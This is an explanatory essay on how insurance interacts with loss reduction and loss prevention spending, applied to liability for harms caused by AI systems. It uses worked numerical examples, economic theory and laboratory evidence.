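# Insurance, loss reduction and loss prevention for harms from AI

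## Insurance, loss reduction and loss prevention

A household or firm that faces a possible loss can buy market insurance, under which an insurer pays for the loss in return for a premium. It can also spend money on loss reduction, which makes the loss smaller if it happens, or on loss prevention, which makes the loss less likely. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished these three responses and worked out how buying insurance changes spending on the other two. Their work is relevant to artificial intelligence because firms that build or use AI systems may owe damages for the harm those systems cause, and some scholars hope that insurers will push such firms to take more care.

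In an invented example, a house has a 1 in 200 chance of a serious fire each year, and a fire would cost the owner $200,000. Fire insurance moves that cost to the insurer without changing the chance of a fire or the damage it would do. A sprinkler might limit the damage to $80,000, though it does not stop a fire from starting. Safer wiring might cut the chance of a fire to 1 in 500, but a fire that did start would do as much damage as before.

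A software company that lets an AI agent maintain its clients' databases has the same three options for handling the risk that the agent deletes a client's records. It can buy insurance that pays the client's claim, keep hourly backups where the agent cannot reach them (loss reduction), or have an employee approve every deletion (loss prevention). This company is a deployer, a firm that uses an AI model in a product or service. The firm that built the model is the developer.

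### Premiums, moral hazard and liability

The insurer of the house expects to pay out $200,000 once in 200 years, or $1,000 a year on average. A premium of exactly $1,000 is a fair premium. Insurers have costs to cover and so charge more, and the excess is the loading: with a loading of 30 percent the owner pays $1,300. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, a study of American health insurance, write the price of insurance as

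(1 + λ) × p / (1 − p),

where p is the chance of loss in the insured pool and λ is the loading. This is the amount a buyer gives up in a year without a loss for each extra dollar in a year with one. For the house it comes to about half a cent at the fair price, and about two-thirds of a cent with the loading.

Either precaution reduces the expected loss from $1,000 to $400 a year. If the insurer takes the precaution into account, the fair premium also falls to $400. Economists call this a risk-based premium. If the insurer charges everyone in the pool the same premium, the owner gets no discount for the sprinkler or the wiring.

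An uninsured owner who dislikes risk will still prefer the sprinkler if both precautions cost the same, because it leaves a loss of $80,000 once in 200 years, while the wiring leaves a loss of $200,000 once in 500. Ehrlich and Yin state the general result, from a 1985 proof by Chang and Ehrlich, that loss reduction narrows the spread of outcomes more than loss prevention when both kinds of spending lower expected income equally. A risk-averse person therefore wants the last dollar spent on prevention to cut the expected loss by more than the last dollar spent on reduction.

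An owner with full cover and a flat premium has little financial reason to install either. Moral hazard is this tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that its strength depends mainly on the policy limit, the most a policy will pay. Insurers try to limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder through a deductible, basing premiums on individual risk, monitoring the policyholder's behaviour, making cover conditional on safety practices, and refusing claims after gross negligence. They can also write an exclusion, which removes a kind of loss from the policy. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but states that the company did not fund the research.

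Precaution has two parts, the care level (how carefully someone does something) and the activity level (how much of it they do). In Trout's example of driving, the activity is miles driven and the care is caution per mile. An AI developer can take more care by testing a model for longer before selling it, or lower its activity by selling the model to fewer customers. Trout concentrates on care, reasoning that insurers usually find it harder to assess.

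The fire policy described so far is first-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder legally owes to others, for example when the fire spreads next door and a court finds the owner at fault. The neighbour suffers that loss, and the owner bears it only to the extent that the law makes the owner pay and the owner has the money. Someone with too few assets to pay for the harm they are liable for is judgment-proof. Much of the harm that people fear from AI would fall on others besides the developer and deployer, so liability insurance matters most here.

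### Two meanings of self-insurance

Ehrlich and Becker called loss reduction "self-insurance" and loss prevention "self-protection". The first name is confusing because businesses use it for something else. IRMI's *Self-insurance*, a glossary entry from an insurance publisher, defines it as a system in which a firm sets aside its own money for losses that it could have insured. Without a formal plan for doing this, the firm simply has no insurance. PropertyCasualty360 (2020), an industry publication, reports that some people in the trade also dislike the word. They argue that insurance requires someone to transfer a risk and someone to pool it with others, and that a firm paying its own losses does neither.

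The plainer term for the business sense is retained risk, meaning loss that a firm bears itself. A firm may retain risk through a captive, an insurer owned by the one firm it insures. This looks like insurance on paper, but the money stays within the corporate group. A mutual, by contrast, is owned jointly by its policyholders and pools their risks.

A sprinkler limits how much of a house burns, while $200,000 in the bank saves none of the house but spares the owner from ruin. Economic usage is a little looser, since Ehrlich and Yin count medical savings accounts as self-insurance on the grounds that they move income from good times to bad. *Prevention and Precaution*, a survey chapter by Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025), uses "prevention" for spending to reduce either the chance or the size of a loss, whereas loss prevention as defined above concerns only the chance.

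### Sorting AI measures

Some measures that AI developers take, or could take, are clearly either loss prevention or loss reduction. Suppose a developer finds that its model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen and withholds that ability. This is a capability restriction, a decision not to train, release or give wide access to a dangerous AI ability. It is loss prevention because fewer people can attempt an attack, but an attack that succeeded by other means would be just as deadly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes two techniques, making a model "unlearn" virology and filtering out requests and answers on the subject. It notes that both may also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. Much of the burden of this kind of prevention, unlike that of rewiring a house, is therefore the uses and sales that the developer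 gives up.

An emergency team with its own fund is a form of loss reduction because it limits the damage after something has gone wrong, by tracing the misuse, warning hospitals or paying for treatment. The fund counts as loss reduction only to the extent that it pays for a response that limits the damage. Compensating victims afterwards changes who bears the loss but does not reduce the damage. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid among their measures against cyberattacks on infrastructure. These two are also loss reduction, because they limit the damage from an attack that succeeds.

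Other measures, including three of the most common for AI, change both the chance of a loss and its size. Lee (1998) observed in *Risk Aversion and Self-Insurance-cum-Protection* that many real precautions do this.

With staged release, a developer opens a system to a small group and widens the group over time. While the group is small, harm is less likely because fewer people can misuse the system, and an unnoticed flaw does less damage because it reaches fewer users. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it also gives the rest of society time to adapt and a chance to see how people use the system. The benefit lasts after access widens if others use that time to patch their software, for example, but if nobody learns or prepares anything, the developer has mostly postponed the loss.

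Limiting who gets access to a model is purely loss prevention for some harms. One person with a pathogen may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the size of the outbreak doesn't depend on how many other customers the developer has. Fraud is different because the losses come in large numbers. Suppose each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of committing one serious fraud with the model, independently of the other users. With 10,000 users, the chance of at least one fraud in a year is about 10 percent, and cutting the number of users to 1,000 lowers it to about 1 percent. With a million users, at least one fraud is practically certain. Cutting the number to 100,000 still leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one, but the expected number of frauds drops from ten to one. This cut is prevention if each fraud counts as a separate loss, but if the loss is the developer's total bill for the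 year, it works mainly by making the bill smaller. An insurance contract also has to define the loss, since a policy limit may apply to each event or to the whole year.

Monitoring that stops misuse partway through is the hardest measure to classify as loss prevention or loss reduction. Suppose a developer faces a 2 percent yearly chance of a $50 million loss and a 3 percent yearly chance of a $2 million loss. It then installs a system that catches half of the large cases when the damage has reached only $2 million.

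| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the $50 million loss | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of the $2 million loss | 3% | 4% |
| Chance of any loss | 5% | 5% |
| Average size of a loss, if one happens | $21.2 million | $11.6 million |
| Expected loss per year | $1.06 million | $0.58 million |

In Ehrlich and Becker's model, which has only "loss" and "no loss", the monitoring system counts as loss reduction because the chance of a loss stays at 5 percent while its average size falls by almost half. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) surveys later models, including one with a large loss, a small loss and no loss. In that model, Peter counts spending as prevention if it lowers the chance of the large loss or the chance of any loss, and raises neither. The monitoring system qualifies because it makes the large loss less likely and leaves the chance of any loss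 at 5 percent. It would not qualify if it created more small losses than the large ones it removed, for instance by wrongly cutting off many customers who then sued.

Monitoring can be correctly labelled as either loss prevention or loss reduction. But insurance may increase spending on one and decrease spending on the other, so predicting its effect on a monitoring budget requires knowing how much of the benefit comes from preventing losses and how much from making them smaller. For measures that do both, it is safer to track the two effects separately than to choose a single label.

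### Whose loss

The sorting so far has mostly left out who suffers the loss. In the earlier example of the agent that deletes a client's records, the client loses the records. The deployer loses what it must pay the client, and may also lose some customers. The developer loses whatever the other two can recover from it. If the developer's contract caps what it owes the deployer, the cap reduces the developer's loss and increases the deployer's, but the records are still lost.

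Peter's survey includes a model of self-protection in which people hire a lawyer to improve their odds in court. For a developer facing a claim, a good lawyer prevents loss by making a payout less likely, but does nothing to prevent the loss to the developer's injured client. Trout notes that critics of relying on insurers cite similar cases, in which insurers encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by box-ticking or hiding information.

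The same measure can also count as loss prevention or loss reduction depending on whose loss is considered, without anyone acting in bad faith. Bernardi and colleagues use the example of a criminal who has an AI model write deceptive emails to break into a company's systems. If the company trains its staff to recognise such emails, it prevents its own loss. For a developer that might owe damages to hundreds of targeted companies, the misuse has already happened, so training that some of those companies pay for is loss reduction, because it lowers the total damages.

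Limited assets also weaken a developer's incentive to reduce the size of a loss. If a developer worth $1 billion would be liable for all of the $10 billion of harm its model could do, an emergency team that halves the harm saves bystanders $5 billion but saves the developer nothing, because it loses its $1 billion either way. Halving the chance of the disaster, however, halves the expected loss for both the developer and bystanders.

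### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues instead divide the field by stages in a chain of harm. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm, which leads to further impact. Society can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy its consequences. In the email example, a company avoids dangerous use by making staff contact details harder to find, defends against the harm by training staff, and remedies the consequences by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand to mislead whoever buys the stolen files.

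If the break-in counts as the loss, avoidance and defence are mostly prevention, and remedy is reduction. Defence also counts as reduction if the loss is instead the sending of the emails. The larger mismatch is that the three-way division leaves out withholding a capability, staged release and access limits. Bernardi and colleagues class these as "capability-modifying" and exclude them because their subject is what society can do once a capability exists and has spread. They expect such restrictions to become less feasible as training gets cheaper and more developers can build a given system. A study of insurance still has to consider these restrictions, because they are the precautions that the developer itself controls.

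Penalties are imposed after a harm, but the threat of them affects the earlier decision whether to act. Liability works in the same way, and liability insurance changes the threat because the insurer pays the damages. Two measures are substitutes if more or cheaper use of one lowers use of the other, and complements if it raises use of the other. Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance and loss reduction tend to be substitutes, while insurance and loss prevention can be complements if premiums reward the prevention. Does that result still hold when the policy covers what AI developers and deployers owe to other people, and would it lead a developer to hold back a dangerous capability that it could otherwise sell?

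## Why cheaper insurance reduces spending on limiting losses

Insurance and loss reduction both leave the buyer better off in a year when the loss happens, at a cost the buyer pays every year. If insurance becomes cheaper, the buyer has less reason to spend money on limiting the loss. Ehrlich and Becker derived this as an exact condition, and *Strategic Risk Reduction* (2026), a theoretical paper, still treats it as a central insight of the field.

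### The condition

Suppose a firm has income W and faces a possible loss. It spends c on loss reduction, which brings the loss down to L(c), and each extra dollar shrinks the loss by less than the dollar before. The firm also buys s units of cover. A unit costs m, payable every year, and pays out one dollar if the loss happens. The firm ends up with

W − c − ms in a year without a loss, and

W − c − ms − L(c) + s in a year with one.

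Write −L′(c) for the amount by which one more dollar of spending shrinks the loss. Imagine that the firm spends that dollar and cuts its cover by exactly the amount that the loss has shrunk. In a bad year the smaller loss and the smaller payout cancel out. In every year, good or bad, the firm pays one dollar more for loss reduction and m × (−L′(c)) less in premium. If the saving is more than a dollar, the firm comes out richer whatever happens, so it should spend more. If the saving is less than a dollar, it should spend less and buy more cover. The best amount of spending is therefore the one at which

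m × (−L′(c)) = 1.

When m falls, a dollar of spending must shrink the loss by more to pay for itself. Only the first dollars spent shrink it that much, so spending c falls.

The condition does not depend on how much the firm dislikes risk, which affects how much cover it buys but not how much it spends on limiting the loss. The chance of a loss affects this spending only through the insurer's price. Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2016), in *Behavioral foundations of the substitutability between insurance and self-insurance*, derive the same condition by maximising expected utility. They also point out that it does not apply to people who buy no insurance. These people have no premium to save, and they spend more on limiting losses the more they dislike risk.

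For example, let L(c) = 100 − 20√c, in millions of dollars. Then −L′(c) = 10/√c, and the condition gives c = 100m². If the price of insurance, m, falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the firm cuts its spending from $4 million to $1 million, and the loss rises from $60 million to $80 million. The table shows the yearly cost, c + mL(c), for a firm that insures all of the remaining loss.

| Spending on loss reduction | Loss if it happens | Yearly cost at m = 0.2 | Yearly cost at m = 0.1 |
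|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 80 | 17 | **9** |
| 4 | 60 | **16** | 10 |
| 9 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

At a fair premium, m equals the chance of the loss, so cover against rare losses is cheap. Limiting a loss does not get cheaper as the loss gets rarer, because a sprinkler costs the same whether a house catches fire often or seldom. In the World Bank paper *Economic Insecurity, Individual Behavior and Social Policy*, Gill and Ilahi (2000) conclude that people will tend to insure against rare losses and deal with frequent ones, such as small dents in a car, themselves. In the example, a firm with a 1 percent chance of loss and a fair premium would spend only $10,000 on limiting the loss and leave it at $98 million.

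### A price effect, with or without moral hazard

This result holds even if the insurer can see every dollar the firm spends on loss reduction. The insurer would still have no reason to change m, because that spending does not alter the chance of a loss and each unit of cover pays one dollar regardless. *The self-insurance clauses puzzle* (Couture, Brunette and colleagues, 2016) solves the model once for an insurer that sees the spending and once for an insurer that does not. When everyone knows the chance of a loss, the condition is the same in both cases. Moral hazard is a different problem, which arises when the premium does not reflect the policyholder's care.

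Spending on limiting losses also depends on how the policy pays out. In Couture and colleagues' model, an insurer that cannot see this spending bases its payout on the loss that would have happened without it, so a policyholder who limits the damage keeps the difference. Liability policies usually pay the actual bill, up to a limit. The insurer then keeps the saving, and a fully covered firm gains nothing from limiting the damage unless its premium falls. In the example with m = 0.1, a fully covered firm with such a policy and a flat premium of 10 would cut its spending from 1 to 0. The price effect accounts for the drop from 4 to 1, and moral hazard accounts for the drop from 1 to 0.

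### When the cut in spending does harm

A drop in spending on loss reduction is not necessarily bad. Suppose the chance of the loss is 10 percent, so the fair price of insurance is 0.1 and a price of 0.2 is twice that. At the higher price, the firm spends 3 more to reduce the loss by 20, which lowers its expected loss by only 2. It overspends on loss reduction because insurance is overpriced. At the fair price, c + mL(c) is the expected cost of the risk, and the firm chooses the spending that minimizes it. If the whole loss falls on the firm, nothing is wasted when it cuts its spending back to 1.

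A subsidy that lowered the price of insurance to 0.05 would be wasteful, because the firm would save less than the expected loss rose. It would spend only 0.25 on limiting the loss, and the loss would be 90. That is a saving of 0.75, against a rise of 1 in the expected loss.

Harm to other people can produce the same waste without any subsidy. Suppose the firm and its insurer together pay for only half of the harm, perhaps because some victims cannot prove their claims, or because the policy covers only part of what the firm owes and the firm cannot pay the rest. The firm then counts a loss of only 50 − 10√c, and the condition gives c = 25m². At the high price of 0.2 it spends 1, which happens to minimise the total expected cost to everyone because the high price offsets the half of the harm that goes unpaid. At the fair price of 0.1 it spends 0.25, and the harm rises from 80 to 90. The firm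 is better off by 0.25 a year and the victims are worse off by 0.5.

Cheaper liability insurance can therefore be good for the policyholder but bad overall, even when the insurer prices it perfectly. The size of the overall loss depends on how much of the harm neither the firm nor its insurer pays for.

### The laboratory test

In a study published by the research centre CIRANO, Pannequin and colleagues tested the substitution result on 117 students and workers in Montreal, whose average age was 30. In each of six rounds, participants received 1,000 units of experimental money and faced a 10 percent chance of losing all of it. They could buy insurance, spend money on loss reduction, do both or do neither. If a loss occurred, the first 5 units spent on loss reduction saved 90 units. Later spending saved less, and the total saved could not exceed 730 units.

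Only the insurance tariff changed between rounds. A unit of cover cost 0.05 (half the fair price), 0.10 (the fair price) or 0.15 (one and a half times the fair price), with or without a fixed fee of 50. The computer picked one round at random and converted its result into real dollars.

| Price per unit of cover | Average insurance bought | Average amount saved by loss reduction | Total protection | Amount the theory says loss reduction should save |
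|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 389 | 219 | 609 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 323 | 277 | 600 | 365 to 415 |
| 0.15 | 287 | 296 | 584 | 570 |

People replaced loss reduction with insurance as insurance became cheaper, but far less than the theory implies. In theory, they should have abandoned loss reduction at the lowest price, but they gave up only about a quarter of it. At the two higher prices, they used too little loss reduction. Among participants who bought both kinds of protection, it typically saved about 273 at the fair price and 445 at the highest. The price had a clearer effect on whether people used loss reduction at all than on how much they used. Among those already using it, the change was too small to rule out chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

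Total protection hardly changed. Pannequin and colleagues suggest that people had a fixed amount of protection in mind and divided it between insurance and loss reduction, without comparing what the last dollar spent on each bought. If so, subsidised insurance would leave people no better protected overall and would make losses larger. The fixed fee led some participants not to buy insurance but had no significant effect on loss reduction, as the theory predicts.

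The participants were individuals protecting small sums of their own against known odds, so the experiment is decent evidence for the direction of the effect but weak evidence for its size in a company. The effect can even reverse for people who enjoy risk. *What if compulsory insurance triggered self-insurance?* (Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette, 2025) reports a further experiment in which compulsory insurance led these people to spend more on limiting losses, while people who dislike risk spent less. An executive who sees a potential disaster as a gamble worth taking might respond like the people who enjoy risk.

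### Incident response at AI developers

Some AI developers plan how to limit the damage from an incident. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's plans to shorten the duration of a hazard by rolling a model back to an earlier version, withdrawing it, and holding regular safety drills. Companies have already taken such steps in minor cases. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025), and Microsoft revoked the access token after its AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data (*When AI Fails, What's Next?*, 2026). But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for tested playbooks and for tools that can automatically restore a known-safe version of a model.

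Preparing to limit losses costs money even in years when nothing happens. Suppose a developer has a 3 percent chance each year of an incident for which it would owe $100 million. For $2 million a year, it can keep a team on call that would withdraw the model within hours and reduce the damages to $60 million. The developer can then buy $40 million less cover. If cover costs 8 cents per dollar, this saves $3.2 million in premium, which is more than the team costs. At the fair price of 3 cents, it saves only $1.2 million, so the developer does better to disband the team and insure the full $100 million.

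Disbanding the team is also the right decision for society if the damages equal the whole harm, because the team costs $2 million and averts an expected $1.2 million of harm. If the damages are only half of the harm, the team averts an expected $2.4 million, and disbanding it is a mistake.

Two features of AI incidents could weaken or reverse this result. The first is that incidents vary widely in size, while Ehrlich and Becker assumed a single possible loss. Bourgeon and Picard (2026), in *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability*, show that with many possible losses, insurance and loss reduction can be complements if the loading is high and the spending does little to reduce the largest losses. A likely reason is that spending on containing medium-sized incidents leaves a poorly insured firm with less money in a catastrophe, when it needs that money most. Cheaper cover against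 catastrophe makes the firm more willing to spend on containment. Both conditions could hold for AI. A response team might be able to handle a wave of fraud but not a runaway cyberattack, and insurers with little data on AI may well charge a high loading.

The other feature is that shutdown may fail. Couture and colleagues cite Briys and others, who found that insurance and loss reduction may be complements when the buyer knows that the loss-reducing measure might not work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down a system confined to data centres as fairly simple, and discusses further tools for tracing and containing a system that has spread beyond them. It recommends that public authorities have this capacity too. A developer's insurance premium would not directly affect what a government spends on that capacity.

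### When an insurer could require the spending

An insurer might make a response team a condition of cover. *On the uselessness of self-insurance clauses?* argues that, in the basic theory, this achieves nothing because the buyer already chooses the best amount of loss reduction given the price of insurance. A clause that demands more only makes the policy less attractive and shrinks the market. Real policies nevertheless contain such clauses. Some require a burglar alarm, for example.

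One good reason for insurers to require loss reduction is that real policies pay actual bills, which is why the firm with a flat premium of 10 in the earlier example spent nothing on it. If the insurer required the firm to spend 1 and lowered the premium to 8, the firm would save 1 a year and the insurer would still break even, provided it could check that the firm complied. Another reason is that participants in the study by Pannequin and colleagues used too little loss reduction at fair and high prices. A requirement could correct this mistake, which prices alone did not.

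Neither reason helps much when the problem is harm that nobody pays for. The $2 million response team reduces the insurer's expected payout by only $1.2 million, however much harm it would spare the victims. An insurer that required the team would have to absorb the $0.8 million difference or risk losing the customer to a rival that did not require it. If the developer owed damages for all of the harm and the policy covered them, the expected payout would fall by $2.4 million, which is more than the team costs, so requiring it would be worthwhile. With a policy limit of $50 million, however, the insurer would pay $50 million whether the damages were $100 million or $60 million, and would have no financial reason to require the team.

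Competition between insurers can also discourage them from developing better response measures. Trout notes that some of the benefit of an insurer's efforts to reduce losses passes to its competitors, and cites research finding that monopoly insurers invest more in such efforts. For example, an insurer that paid to design and test a shutdown playbook for AI developers would find it hard to stop its rivals' customers from using it.

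## When insurance encourages loss prevention

Safer wiring, unlike a sprinkler, makes a fire less likely, so each dollar of fire cover costs the insurer less to provide. If the insurer passes that saving on, an insured owner has a reason to improve the wiring that an uninsured owner lacks. But the insured owner also loses less in a fire, which weakens the incentive to prevent one. Ehrlich and Becker showed that the first effect can outweigh the second, so that buying insurance raises spending on loss prevention. Whether it does depends heavily on how likely the loss is.

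### Three cases

Suppose a firm has wealth W and may suffer a loss of fixed size L. It spends r on loss prevention, which lowers the chance of the loss to p(r), and each extra dollar lowers the chance by less than the dollar before. U(x) is the value, or utility, that the firm's owner gets from final wealth x. A risk-averse owner values an extra dollar more when poor than when rich.

An uninsured firm ends up with W − r in a year without a loss and W − r − L in a year with one. Its best level of spending satisfies

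−p′(r) × [U(W − r) − U(W − r − L)] = p(r) × U′(W − r − L) + (1 − p(r)) × U′(W − r).

The left side is the benefit of the last dollar spent on prevention, which equals the fall in the chance of a loss multiplied by the utility that a loss destroys. The right side is the utility given up by spending that dollar, averaged over years with and without a loss.

If the firm has full cover at a flat premium P, it ends up with W − r − P whatever happens. Each dollar it spends on prevention makes it a dollar poorer, so it spends nothing.

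In the third case the firm has full cover at a fair premium that tracks its spending. It ends up with W − r − p(r) × L, again whatever happens, and is richest when

−p′(r) × L = 1.

It keeps spending until the last dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

To compare the three, suppose two firms each have wealth of 100 and could lose 90. Utility is the logarithm of wealth, so losing half of one's money lowers utility by the same amount at any level of wealth. The loss is likely for one firm, with probability p(r) = 0.8 − 0.1√r, and rare for the other, with p(r) = 0.02 − 0.01√r.

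| | Spending against the likely loss | Spending against the rare loss |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Full cover, flat premium | 0 | 0 |
| Full cover, fair premium that tracks spending | 20.3 | 0.2 |

Insurance with the right premium raises spending on preventing the likely loss almost tenfold and lowers the chance of that loss from 66 percent to 35 percent, so insurance and loss prevention are complements in this case. For the rare loss, the same kind of insurance cuts prevention spending by five-sixths and raises the chance of a loss from 0.9 percent to 1.55 percent.

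In a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, Ehrlich and Becker write that insurance discourages prevention by narrowing the gap between good and bad years, while a premium that falls with prevention encourages it. Forty years later, Ehrlich and Yin wrote that the outcome depends largely on whether insurers monitor prevention and reward it. They thought this unlikely for typical health policies, which charge a whole community the same price. In the table, spending on prevention is zero unless the premium falls with prevention, and the right-hand column shows that even such a premium is not always enough.

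### Why the chance of the loss matters

A firm with full cover and a fair premium that tracks its precautions will pay for a measure up to the amount it saves in premium. If the possible loss is 90, a measure that cuts the chance of that loss from 80 percent to 70 percent is worth 9 to the firm, and one that cuts it from 2 percent to 1 percent is worth 0.9.

An uninsured firm with logarithmic utility would pay only about 2.7 for the first measure, because it will probably suffer the loss anyway and then have to pay for the measure out of the 10 it has left. It would pay about 2.1 for the second measure, because the measure halves its chance of near-ruin and the firm can pay for it comfortably in 99 years out of 100.

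The table gives the most that each firm would pay to lower the chance by one percentage point, from different starting points.

| Chance before the measure | Insured firm | Uninsured firm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.23 |
| 2% | 0.9 | 2.07 |

The switch comes where a dollar, averaged over good and bad years, is worth exactly as much to the uninsured firm as the average dollar that the loss would take away. For a small measure, the insured firm will pay more if

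p > {[U(W) − U(W − L)] / L − U′(W)} / [U′(W − L) − U′(W)].

In the example, the right side is about 17 percent. Under quadratic utility, where the value of an extra dollar falls at a constant rate as wealth rises, it is exactly 50 percent for a loss of any size.

An example from Peter illustrates the 50 percent figure. Someone with 200 faces a 65 percent chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to reduce the chance to 35 percent. The payment equals the fall in the expected loss, so average wealth is 135 either way, and the variance is also the same. A person with quadratic utility, who considers only average and variance, is indifferent. A person with logarithmic utility refuses, because paying would lower their worst possible wealth from 100 to 70. With full insurance at a fair premium that reflected the precaution taken, everyone would be indifferent to the precaution at a price of 30 and would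 accept it at 29.

Most people who worry about AI catastrophes think of events with a low yearly chance, below the level at which insurance starts to encourage prevention. The complement result therefore does not by itself show that insurance encourages the prevention of rare catastrophes. In the example, insurance discourages it, even though the insurer sees every precaution and prices it perfectly.

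The switching point falls as the loss grows. With logarithmic utility and wealth of 100, it is 39 percent for a loss of 50, 17 percent for a loss of 90, 3.7 percent for a loss of 99 and 0.6 percent for a loss of 99.9. If a disaster would leave a firm with almost nothing, the firm hesitates to spend even that small remainder on prevention, and insurance frees it to do so. Insurance could therefore encourage prevention of a nearly total loss even when the chance of that loss is 1 percent. This assumes that the last few dollars are extremely valuable, which is plausible for a household but less so for a company's shareholders.

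A loss that looks rare over the one-year term of an insurance policy may be fairly likely over the life of a precaution against it. Peter calculates that an American home had about a 1 percent chance of being burgled in 2017. Over 15 years, which is about how long a burglar alarm lasts, that becomes about 14 percent if the years are independent. Similarly, if a developer redesigns its data centre once to protect a model from theft, the relevant chance is that of a theft over the data centre's life.

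### Risk aversion and prudence

A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about its average wealth, also spends until −p′(r) × L = 1 when it has no insurance. Full cover at a fair premium that adjusts to spending on prevention therefore makes a risk-averse firm spend as much as a risk-neutral one. Whether such insurance encourages prevention depends on whether uninsured risk-neutral firms spend more on prevention than uninsured risk-averse firms do.

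*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984), a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, found that more risk-averse people spend more on loss reduction but, contrary to intuition, not necessarily more on loss prevention. Peter's survey explains why. If the utilities of two people, one more risk-averse than the other, are scaled so that the loss hurts both equally, both gain the same from a given fall in its chance. But giving up a dollar hurts the more risk-averse person more than the other in a year with the loss, and less in a year without it. If the loss is likely, the first difference outweighs the second, and the more risk-averse person spends less on prevention.

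In *The Self-Protection Problem*, Peter (2025) calls clean predictions about prevention "notoriously difficult" even in the simplest model. Jullien and others showed in 1999 that the more risk-averse of two people spends more on prevention if and only if the chance of loss is small enough. As Peter notes, how small depends on both people's preferences and on the chance of loss that the less risk-averse one has chosen, so the rule is hard to test. He also reports a theorem by Sweeney and Beard that, for any two people with different attitudes to risk, there is one preventive technology on which the first spends more and another on which the second spends more. Since insurance with a perfect premium makes a cautious buyer risk-neutral, it must encourage some kinds of prevention and discourage others.

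Prudence is part of the difficulty. In economics, a prudent person is one whose marginal utility falls quickly at low wealth and then levels off (U‴ > 0), and who therefore saves more when the future becomes more uncertain. Prudent people especially dislike facing risks when they are already poor. Money spent on prevention is gone even if the loss happens, so it makes the worst outcome worse. Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, conclude that prudence and prevention tend to be "opponents rather than allies". If a risk-neutral person would choose a loss probability of one half, every prudent person spends less on prevention than the risk-neutral person. If that probability is lower, risk aversion raises spending while prudence reduces it.

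The switching point in the example is 17 percent instead of 50 because logarithmic utility is prudent and quadratic utility is not. Prudence makes the uninsured spend less on prevention, which widens the range of losses for which insurance encourages prevention.

This reasoning assumes that people pay for prevention out of the same year's wealth as the loss. Developers usually pay for safety testing well before any harm occurs. Menegatti (2009), in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, found that prudence then raises prevention, because the spending no longer reduces wealth in the year of the loss. However, Peter reports that Eeckhoudt and Gollier's results hold again once people can save and borrow, because a prudent person then builds up a reserve instead of paying for prevention. Hofmann and Peter (2016), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, likewise find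 that when people can save, those who are more risk-averse spend more on prevention only if the loss is unlikely enough. Large firms can save and borrow, so the one-year model is a reasonable guide to them in this respect.

Laboratory results give the theory some support. In the experiments that Peter surveys, prudent people generally spent less on prevention. Two experiments found no effect of risk aversion. A third found that it increased prevention, especially when the chance of loss was below one half, which is what the theory predicts for rare losses.

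Nobody knows the odds of most AI disasters, and theory offers little guidance on how that affects prevention. Some people dislike unknown odds more than known ones. Peter describes a model by Snow in which this dislike raises spending on prevention, because spending lowers both the chance of the loss and the uncertainty about that chance. Alary and others dropped the assumption that spending has both effects and found conditions under which the dislike lowers spending. Safety research that shows a developer how dangerous its AI system is might fit Snow's model, but a filter that blocks some dangerous requests and leaves the developer just as unsure about the rest might not.

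### When the insurer cannot see the precaution

An insurer can base a premium only on what it observes, and it is far from certain that insurers can observe the precautions that matter for AI. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) treats care that the insurer observes and care that it does not as separate problems. When care is hidden, the usual remedy is a deductible or other partial cover. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) traces this idea to Kenneth Arrow's work in 1963. The best contract balances protection against risk with the incentive to take care.

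The firm with wealth of 100 and a 2 percent chance of losing 90 illustrates how much of the loss must stay with the policyholder. A measure that costs 0.5 would cut the chance to 1 percent. The last column of the table gives the certain wealth that the owner would value as highly as each arrangement, assuming fair premiums.

| Arrangement | Does the firm buy the measure? | Equivalent certain wealth |
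|---|---|---|
| No insurance | Yes | 97.2 |
| Full cover, insurer cannot see the measure | No | 98.2 |
| Deductible of 40, insurer cannot see the measure | Yes | 98.5 |
| Full cover, insurer can see the measure | Yes | 98.6 |

The measure is worth buying only if the deductible is at least about 40, so the firm must bear over two-fifths of the loss itself to have a reason to spend 0.5. Both the firm and anyone the loss would hurt are then better off than under full cover. The firm still takes no more precaution than it would without insurance, because it would have bought this measure anyway. Partial cover limits how much insurance reduces prevention, but only a premium that rewards precaution can raise prevention above the uninsured level.

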